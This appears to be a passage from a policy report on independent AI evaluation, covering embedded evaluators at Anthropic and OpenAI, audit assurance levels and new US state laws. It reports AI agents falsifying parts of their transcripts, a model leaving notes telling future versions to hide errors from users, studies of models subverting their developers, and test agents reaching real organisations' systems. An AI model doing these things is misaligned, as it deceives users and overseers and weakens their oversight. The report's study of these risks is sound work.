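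METR's questions also led OpenAI to provide better evidence. After METR raised doubts in its first report about how OpenAI had put the data together, OpenAI invited the team back to resolve them. When METR then noted in its second report that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back again and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. The investigators ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that the team had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable.

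OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report, so METR paraphrased some others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

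A month earlier, according to The Decoder, METR had said that a full investigation should establish whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the cause, and that this work could take weeks or months. The August inquiry answered more basic questions about what the agents did and how they reasoned.

METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 by its own estimate. That is about 3% of the contributions it received in 2024, so a smaller evaluator could hardly have paid for the same analysis. METR also knew that its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. It admits that this concern influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

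### Anthropic's three tiers

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding independent evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that, during negotiations over the terms, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and disclose any redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day.

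The arrangement is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may require redactions. Those in the top tier can publish on similar terms and have access much like an employee's.

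METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture are off limits. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

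Excluding architecture, meaning the design of the network itself, could become a problem. Evaluators often rely on reading a model's written reasoning, and a new design could let the model reason more in a form that people cannot read. METR might notice the effect during testing without being able to see the cause.

Anthropic has also set out four conditions for evaluators of frontier models: expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. Its other partnerships do not yet meet all of them. SecureBio needs permission to publish. Anthropic pays Accenture's evaluators, and Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, whose AI tools it promotes to companies. In a September blog post quoted by CNBC, Anthropic said it was paying because the work was important and urgent, and that in the long term the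 money should come from pooled or government sources.

Six people are also very few for a company of Anthropic's size. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice. He also warned that the METR team will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He is right that METR cannot check everything, but it can still do useful work if it picks its own subjects and reports which ones it left out.

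### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each will work on alignment (whether models do what people intend) or on the safeguards for models during training and internal use. The agreements do not cover areas such as biology.

Apollo has the most detailed public terms, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims:

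1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

OpenAI has reason to ask about training. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the company had already found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising future versions of itself to hide errors from users.

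METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, which can teach it to cheat if the scoring is poor. METR will choose its own priorities within that run. It also has a preliminary agreement for another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after the main training.

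Goodfire will analyse the internals of models to help monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that Goodfire turned down a possible acquisition by OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which suggests it values its independence.

If all six of Apollo's staff work full time, they will do about 100 person-weeks of work in four months. That is close to the 120 person-weeks for the deep study in the illustration of CAISI's budget, and far more than SecureBio could do with Astra in four business days.

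Apollo's access at OpenAI is more limited than METR's at Anthropic. It covers only the agreed claims, certain models and certain periods. OpenAI may withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo may suggest people.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from them, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, but readers may have to accept a finding without seeing the reasons for it.

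The rule on conversations is stricter. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently, for instance from the system's logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers might not learn that the monitor had been off.

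### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

In September, after Amodei's proposal, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators. The signatories include people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, who stand to benefit from better terms, but also independent academics such as the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The table compares the letter with the best-documented arrangement at each company.

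| | Minimum conditions | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI systems, serious incidents and company practices | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion |
| Staff and duration | No set number; several organisations across the main risk areas | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Equal to that of senior staff doing similar risk work, except for sensitive customer and third-party data | Roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk staff, except for customer data, privileged information and architecture | Material relevant to the agreed claims, models and periods |
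| Talking to employees | Candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff | Employees may share information as with a colleague | Only authorised employees whom OpenAI selects |
| Redaction | For a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as security and privacy | Narrow categories set in advance, which METR may dispute publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo may explain the effect |
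| Publication | Evaluator keeps full editorial control | No company veto | Two reports; information from conversations needs confirmation |

Neither arrangement meets all of the letter's conditions. Anthropic excludes architecture from what it shares with METR, which goes beyond the letter's exception for sensitive data about customers and other third parties. But METR's access at Anthropic is much closer to the letter's standard than Apollo's at OpenAI, especially for conversations with staff.

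The letter also says evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer, a condition Accenture does not meet. METR does better because its *Featured Research* rules out payment for risk assessment. METR still relies on developers for access and free use of their models, and it says this encourages a cordial relationship with them. NPR reported that METR shares a research centre with some developers' employees, and that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such employees.

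Altman responded to Amodei's proposal the day it appeared and, in Mowshowitz's account, pledged that OpenAI would also have embedded evaluators with employee-level access. The November agreements fall short of that standard because the assessors get only some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's announcement cited its commitments under the White House Accord but not Altman's pledge, and he reads this as a sign that the company is backing away from the pledge. He still welcomes the agreements and considers all four assessors good choices.

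In OpenAI's defense, it has started giving outside evaluators access. It describes the access as deep, calls the agreements a first phase, and plans more embedded work in the longer term. Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights of access and disclosure. Some accounts also describe the pledge more loosely than Mowshowitz does. In October, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) said only that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in expanding access for third-party evaluators, which OpenAI has done.

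If Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic, it has not yet done so. The next phase will be better evidence of its intentions. OpenAI could let evaluators choose whom to interview without revealing customer data or trade secrets to the public.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Shortly before these agreements, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his statement that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Korbak believes he was actually fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

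Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. Wang warned that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups could be next.

OpenAI denies all of this. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it says that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that an internal investigation found a significant breach of trust beyond what their open letter described. It also says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation and said the misconduct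 went further than that.

The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can have a legitimate reason to dismiss people who share secrets outside its procedures. But OpenAI says it generally keeps individual cases private, which prevents outsiders from checking the accusation. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from working with METR. That has not happened so far. METR published its test of OpenAI's monitoring two weeks later, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November.

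The dismissals could still weaken evaluations. An employee who has seen a colleague fired may answer METR's questions as briefly as possible, and evaluators often learn which records to ask for by talking to staff. The minimum conditions include candid conversations with employees and protection for evaluators against retaliation, but they do not explicitly protect the employees who talk to them. With a written list of what they may share with an embedded evaluator, staff would know when they were safe and the company could identify a real leak.

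### When the tests themselves are a hazard

Private evaluators can also cause harm. In 2026, several cyber tests went wrong and models reached real organisations' systems, as they did in UK AISI's July incident. Some of these tests involved outside contractors. ITPro attributed incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigurations at Irregular, which several statements about the incidents mention.

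When several developers rely on the same contractor, one faulty set-up can affect all of them. Developers therefore need to check a contractor's test environment before they put a capable agent in it, and someone needs to be able to stop the test quickly. An evaluator should also have outside help investigating its own incidents, for the same reason developers should. In August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, which is reassuring but is not an independent check.

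Attackers also target evaluators. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and they later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes that they reached no sensitive information in either case. METR holds secrets from several leading developers but has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so an attacker might find it easier to break into than any of those developers. Embedded work helps because evaluators can leave the most sensitive material on the developer's own machines, as METR's team can at Anthropic.

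### How much an audit can establish

Outsiders who examine Heron might spend four days with the model or four months inside the company, so a buyer needs to know how thorough the examination was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can assess | Status |
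|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly a particular system | The peak of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word | Risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
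| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to test the company's honesty | Whether the company has deceived the auditor in any important way | Not yet feasible |

Auditors need more evidence at higher levels. It can include the model's internals, training records, the allocation of computing power, records of management decisions, and interviews with staff. For example, Heron's developer might claim that it tested the same version it sells. At the lowest level, an auditor might accept the developer's word. At AAL-2, she might compare the test records with the release records and interview the engineers. At AAL-4, she would need to be able to tell whether the developer had forged the records.

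METR's access at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2, since it can see internal systems and study company practices as well as models. The Hugging Face investigation shows why the higher levels are difficult. METR depended on OpenAI to hand over the relevant transcripts, and some of the agents had falsified parts of them. An auditor at the highest level would have to rule out serious deception by the company and also deal with deception by its models.

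Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four groups of risks: misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. OpenAI's first agreements deal mainly with unintended behaviour, so readers of even a very thorough report from Apollo would learn little about whether someone could steal the model.

The paper's more than 40 listed authors, who do not necessarily agree with every claim, include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce. These organizations would probably get more work if developers adopted the paper's proposals. But the proposed scale would make it harder for an evaluator to oversell a quick test, because its report would have to state the test's assurance level.

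A model's next update can make an audit out of date, so Brundage and colleagues recommend that each audit list the assumptions it depends on, and that its conclusions lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. Under this rule, parts of Apollo's four-month assessment could lapse before its reports come out.

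## How a market for independent AI assessment would be built

A hospital could use an assurance level to judge how thoroughly someone had examined Heron, but the level would not give Heron's developer a reason to pay for the examination. A market for assessments needs buyers, competent sellers, a common standard and a consequence for failing.

A duty to be assessed, a strict standard and consequences for failing depend on each other. If a law made every developer buy an assessment but did not define one, Heron's developer could hire a friendly consultant for two days, and an assessor who insisted on six weeks would lose the business. If there were a strict standard but no duty to be assessed against it, developers with weak models would not get assessed. If failing had no consequences, a developer could buy a rigorous report and ignore it.

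A few dozen evaluators sell AI assessments today, mainly to the developers they assess. A private market would still need government, because someone has to create demand, decide who is competent and penalise failure. The main proposals differ in how much of this the government does itself.

### What private assessors could do better

Fully assessing a general-purpose model takes many kinds of expertise. Matt O'Shaughnessy and colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, mention privacy, mental health, cybersecurity and physical safety in their guidelines, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. They also want audits to examine the incentives inside AI companies. A government office of 25 people cannot employ specialists in everything, but a market can support separate firms for different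 fields, as it already does with SecureBio in biology and Irregular in cybersecurity.

Private firms can offer salaries above the federal pay scale and hire without waiting for Congress to pass a budget, as Vals AI's rapid growth shows.

Competition among assessors could improve the tests. If every developer faced the same government test, each would learn to prepare for it, but preparing for several assessors with different methods would be harder. When two assessors disagree about Heron, outsiders also learn where the evidence is weak.

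Private assessors depend less on any one administration than government assessors do. The White House forced out a CAISI director after four days, which it could not have done to the head of METR, a private assessor. But a government that licenses assessors can threaten to revoke the licence of any whose findings it dislikes, so a licensing law needs to limit the grounds for revocation.

Competition among assessors can also do harm when developers choose their own, because developers may prefer lenient ones, as bond sellers did with rating agencies before 2008. To prevent this, each of the main designs would have the government oversee the assessors.

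### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, now at Anthropic, first proposed a market for independent AI assessment in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Their 2023 paper, *Regulatory Markets*, developed the idea, and a law journal published an updated version in 2026.

Hadfield and Clark designed their scheme to solve two problems. The first is that legislatures struggle to turn broad aims into technical requirements for AI, so they rely on industry to write the standards. The second is that those standards involve choices about values, such as how much risk to accept in return for faster innovation, and Hadfield and Clark think people who answer to voters should make those choices.

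1. The government sets an outcome. It could be a number, such as the rate at which a bank's AI approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars.
2. The government licenses private regulators that can show they achieve this outcome.
3. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one.
4. The government audits the regulators and can act against those that fall short.

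These regulators would have more power than an evaluator such as METR. They could write rules for the companies that hire them, monitor compliance and penalise violations. One that regulates banks might build software that continually samples a bank's transactions and checks how its AI systems perform.

Hadfield and Clark expect competition to attract investment in such tools, which they think the public sector is unlikely to build. Their doubt about the public sector seems too pessimistic for testing, since UK AISI has built its own cyber ranges and CAISI has built its own benchmarks. It is more plausible for software that has to run inside hundreds of companies.

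A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries and adapt its service to each country's goals. Governments could agree to accept each other's assessments, so that Heron's developer would not need a full assessment in every country where it sells.

The scheme works best for harms that happen often enough to measure. A government can compare fraud rates at two banks after a few months, but catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose two private regulators each approve 20 models a year. Each model that the careful regulator approves has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and each model that the lax one approves has a 1-in-100 chance. After five years and 100 approvals each, the chance that no approved model has caused a catastrophe is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, for the careful regulator and 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, for the lax one. A government that judged them by outcomes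 would therefore have a better than one-in-three chance of finding nothing wrong with the lax regulator, and it could find a problem only after a catastrophe had happened.

The government would need to check the regulators' work more directly. It could repeat a sample of their tests, or give each of them a model with a deliberately hidden flaw and see which ones find it. Both checks require skilled government testers, such as those at CAISI.

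Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not suit every circumstance. They also point to some support from industry. In 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had long wanted to leave AI regulation to industry, called for a market in AI testing companies.

### Fathom's independent verification organizations

Andrew Freedman's nonprofit, Fathom, proposes a similar division of labour but would let developers decide whether to take part. Lawmakers would decide which risks matter, and IVOs would work out how to test for them, revising their methods as models changed. Freedman argues that technical decisions should be left to experts who can keep up with the technology, and that developers should get something in return for volunteering.

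California's SB 813 began as a detailed legal version of this idea. The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis for state senators, *SB 813* (2026), names Fathom as the bill's source. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises the successive drafts, which show how much the bill changed.

In an early draft, the state's Attorney General would designate private bodies for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant would submit a plan for keeping the risks of the models it certified acceptable. The plan would have to cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, malicious persuasion, and models that act autonomously or escape their developer's control. The Attorney General would set minimum requirements for the plans and write rules on conflicts of interest. A designated body would certify models and withdraw the certificate from any that stopped meeting its requirements.

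In return, a certified developer would get a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. If Heron contributed to an injury while it held a certificate, the court would assume that Heron's developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person produced enough evidence to show otherwise.

The draft left a lot of power with the private bodies. In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government sets the acceptable level of risk before anyone applies for a licence. Under the draft, an applicant would propose how to reach an acceptable level, and the Attorney General would judge whether the proposal was good enough. An Attorney General without technical staff might find it hard to reject a proposal.

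### Ball's private governance

Dean Ball proposed a larger reward for developers in his 2025 paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Under his plan, a government commission licenses private bodies, which publish safety and security standards. Developers can choose to join one of these bodies, which then audits them regularly. A certified developer gets a safe harbour from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models.

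The safe harbour does not apply if the developer has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A developer that breaks the standards can lose its certificate, and a private body can lose its licence for negligence, such as ignoring a developer's violations.

Ball thinks lawsuits are a poor way to make AI policy, because judges and juries would set the rules one case at a time, after the harm, and without much technical knowledge. A safe harbour would give developers clearer rules in advance. But the threat of lawsuits is one of the few things that make developers consider harm to people who never bought their products. If a criminal used Heron to shut down a hospital, the hospital could sue the criminal, who might be in another country or have no money. Under Ball's plan, it could sue Heron's developer only by proving something much worse than ordinary carelessness.

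In 2026 Ball called for a simpler system, in which certified auditors would check each company against its own safety framework. This could start sooner, because California already requires large developers to publish such frameworks and nobody would have to agree on a common standard first. Officials also wouldn't have to decide what level of safety is enough.

Audits could encourage developers to promise less. Suppose Heron's developer promises to finish its biological tests two weeks before every release, and an auditor finds that it finished them only two days before. The developer could start testing earlier next time, but removing the deadline from the framework would be easier. A law could discourage this by requiring companies to announce and explain every change that weakens a commitment.

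The table compares the original proposals. For Fathom's idea, it uses the early draft of SB 813.

| | Regulatory markets | IVOs in the early SB 813 | Ball's 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | The government | The private body proposes a plan that must meet the state's minimum requirements | The private body publishes standards |
| Who licenses assessors | The government | The Attorney General | A government commission |
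| Who pays the assessor | The companies it regulates | Developers that want a certificate | Developers that opt in |
| Whether developers must take part | Yes | No | No |
| What the developer gains | It meets a legal duty and can choose its regulator | A presumption of reasonable care | A safe harbour from lawsuits over customers' misuse |
| How an assessor loses its licence | By failing to achieve the government's outcomes | By failing to win renewal after three years, or by having its designation revoked | By acting negligently, for instance by ignoring violations |

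Developers pay the assessors in all three designs, so the government would need to watch for assessors that win customers by being lenient, especially in the voluntary schemes, where a developer that dislikes every assessor can leave.

### What happened to California's liability protection

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, after the presumption of reasonable care had been removed from the bill. In the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Heron's developer can tell the court about its audit, but the court does not have to presume that the developer took reasonable care.

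The change greatly weakens demand. Suppose Heron's developer has a 1% chance each year of losing a lawsuit that would cost it $1 billion, which is an expected loss of $10 million a year. Suppose also that a full assessment costs $4 million. If a certificate halved the chance of losing, it would save the developer $5 million a year and be worth buying. If the assessment is just one more piece of evidence and lowers the chance by a tenth, it saves only $1 million, less than it costs.

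There was a good reason to drop the presumption, though. If the assessment did not make Heron any safer, the developer's $5 million saving would come entirely out of victims' compensation. The presumption was fair only if certificates reduced harm, and nobody can yet show that they would.

The enacted law does not require any developer to hire an IVO. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, the criteria for becoming one. An IVO must have enough technical expertise and be free from the control of the company it assesses. It may accept payment from that company at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

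The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. These procedures must take into account conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence. The list does not include passing a model that later causes a disaster, though that might count as evidence of incompetence. Each IVO must report annually on its methods and on changes to its governance and funding, but it does not have to report the results of its assessments. The state could therefore fail to notice that an IVO passes every model it assesses.

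An earlier draft of the law would have done more to create a common standard. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* describes a version with a state commission and both minimum and advanced safety standards. The final law omits the commission and requires the agency to draw on existing standards and set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

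The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the law as a voluntary, flexible framework. Its main value for now is that it will produce a list of assessors the state considers competent, which other laws could then refer to. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, predicted in MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and described California's new laws as a first step towards audit requirements.

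### A register of auditors

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out "covered" audits. The state says registration is not an endorsement.

A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A test of whether Heron can help someone make a pathogen would probably fall outside this definition unless a law required the test. California's frontier AI law also does not require developers to have an audit. So the register will regulate auditors, but California has given frontier developers little reason to hire them.

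The rules themselves are useful. An auditor must describe the limits of each audit, including anything in scope that it did not assess and any important gaps in its access. If SecureBio's four days with Astra had been a covered audit, SecureBio would have had to explain in its report what the short schedule left out. Auditors may not review their own work, must keep their evidence for ten years, and may not stop employees from reporting violations to the authorities. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

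An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could apply as soon as their work on it ends. People who had important responsibility for the subject of an audit while working at the company must still wait 12 months before they can audit it.

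Licensed accountants can satisfy the law's independence rules more easily than other evaluators, by following their profession's own standards. This could quickly bring large, experienced firms into the market. But accountants mostly know how to check records and controls, so they would need to hire other experts to judge a cyber evaluation.

The register could be expensive for a small field. *AB 1405* (California Senate Committee on Appropriations, 2025) reported a state estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the scheme. If 50 auditors split a cost of $5 million equally, each would pay $100,000 a year. The final scheme may cost less, and it may attract many more auditors because it covers all kinds of AI. But a flat fee could still hurt small nonprofits much more than accounting firms.

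California may go further. Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November 2026 whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the companies with the most powerful systems, and whether it should define an adequate AI audit. A definition would supply part of the common standard that SB 813 leaves open, and a requirement for embedded evaluators would create buyers for independent assessment.

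### Illinois creates some buyers

The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law in Illinois in early July 2026, creates buyers for independent AI assessment. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year.

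Cooley gives 2028 as the date for the whole law, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) both say the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit duty a year later. After that, a company that grows past the revenue limit has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, examines its internal controls, and identifies important violations. Because the law requires developers to follow their own frameworks, the audit is close to Ball's 2026 idea. The law also sets minimum requirements for these frameworks, which must define thresholds for catastrophic risk, protect the weights of unreleased models, and cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around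 human oversight.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send the report to the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General. The public learns more from this than from CAISI's tests, which are unpublished. But a yearly audit is slow compared with the pace of model releases.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and the fines are small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $3 million fine is 0.015% of that revenue. The European Commission could fine a company of about that size up to 200 times as much.

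Publicity and lawsuits may matter more. Cooley warns developers that an audit report can guide regulators and become evidence in court. If the auditor tells Heron's developer about a weak safeguard and the developer does nothing, a later victim can use the report to argue that the developer knew. This gives developers a strong reason to fix what auditors find, but also a reason to choose a less thorough auditor.

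O'Shaughnessy thinks legal duties also change how companies treat assessors. An organisation that needs an assessment for legal reasons tends to do the minimum, which makes it harder for the assessor to win support for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, thinks strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing just for show. They could both be right, depending on how much the law demands. Companies can do the minimum if the law requires only a signed report, but they will find it harder to pass off a superficial audit as a good one if it specifies access, time and methods.

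State laws can also conflict, so a developer would prefer one national audit to several state ones. The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would put testing requirements into federal law. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote on it in September. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, also supports it.

### What Europe does when nobody is available

The European Union addresses the shortage of assessors in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models fall into the Act's highest-risk class agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test those models, in addition to running their own tests.

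A developer can skip the external evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the Code's process. It can also do so if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The Code's example of such a search is a public call lasting 20 business days. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

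The second exception is sensible in such a small field, because a strict rule could keep a model off the market just because every suitable evaluator was busy. But developers could abuse it. Heron's developer could offer five days of access and tight limits on publication, then report that no suitable evaluator had accepted. To prevent this, the European Commission would need to check the terms the developer had offered.

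Signatories also promise to give external evaluators free access to their models after release. This helps university researchers and small nonprofits, who may not win contracts to test models before release. But evaluators still need money for salaries, so free access does more to expand opportunities for testing than to create paid demand for it.

Jefferson Public Radio reported that nearly 30 countries had supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluation. If these countries accepted the same assessments, an evaluator could sell one report in many markets, as Hadfield and Clark hope. O'Shaughnessy thinks it will be very hard to create an international framework before the United States has its own.

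### The White House Accord

For now, the federal government relies on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026), the companies agreed to work with independent auditors to assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to stop their AI tools from breaking into other systems.

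The timetable came later. Administration officials met the companies on 3 December, and CNA reported the dates that the White House announced afterwards.

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls that monitor models' alignment |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
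| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance |

The companies are to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards in place, so at first the auditors may have little to check against. The standards are also internal, so they could differ between companies. One company's auditor might spend months checking how agents behave during training while another's might review a policy document, and both companies could say they had kept their promise.

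The Accord creates up to six buyers at once, which is a lot for such a small field. OpenAI and Anthropic already have agreements with evaluators. Nvidia mainly sells chips, so it is less clear what its auditor will examine.

There is no obvious penalty for breaking the Accord. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes that the Accord appears not to be legally binding. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal work on AI, but nothing published by early October gave the force a role in enforcing the Accord. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets.

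Andrew Ferguson, another of the Force's leaders, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. The commission might have a case against a company that advertised an external audit that never took place, but it would have a much weaker case against one that hired an auditor and gave it almost nothing to do.

The Force has 120 days to review AI risks and existing laws, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Counting from the announcement, the review period ends on 1 February 2027, the day after the last deadline in the table. Clayton will therefore know which companies met their deadlines, but he will probably have seen few real audit results. He has already said that existing consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with harm from AI.

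### Letting the industry police itself

Trump has described the Accord as the industry regulating itself. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that the signatories would meet regularly to discuss standards. These meetings could grow into a self-regulatory body that writes common rules, employs or approves assessors, and disciplines members.

Finance has an example that Clayton will know from the SEC, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers. Its members fund it, and it examines them and can fine or expel them from the business. This arrangement works because brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and because the SEC supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

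A similar body for AI could supply much of what the Accord lacks. It could set one standard for all its members and pay assessors from their fees, so Heron's developer could no longer replace an assessor who annoyed it. It could also offer private-sector salaries to hire people who understand the technology.

But if the six signatories ran it, they would be writing rules for their own competitors. A requirement for a $4 million audit would hardly matter to Google but might ruin a start-up. The companies could also agree to keep the standard low, since each would save money if all of them did less. Talks between competitors about when to release products can also raise antitrust problems.

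An AI version of FINRA would need a law that required developers to join and gave a public agency the power to reject the body's rules. Without such a law, a company facing expulsion could leave and keep selling its model. Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, so a voluntary body is more likely for now. It could still be useful for agreeing on test methods and sharing incident reports.

### Insurers and large customers as buyers

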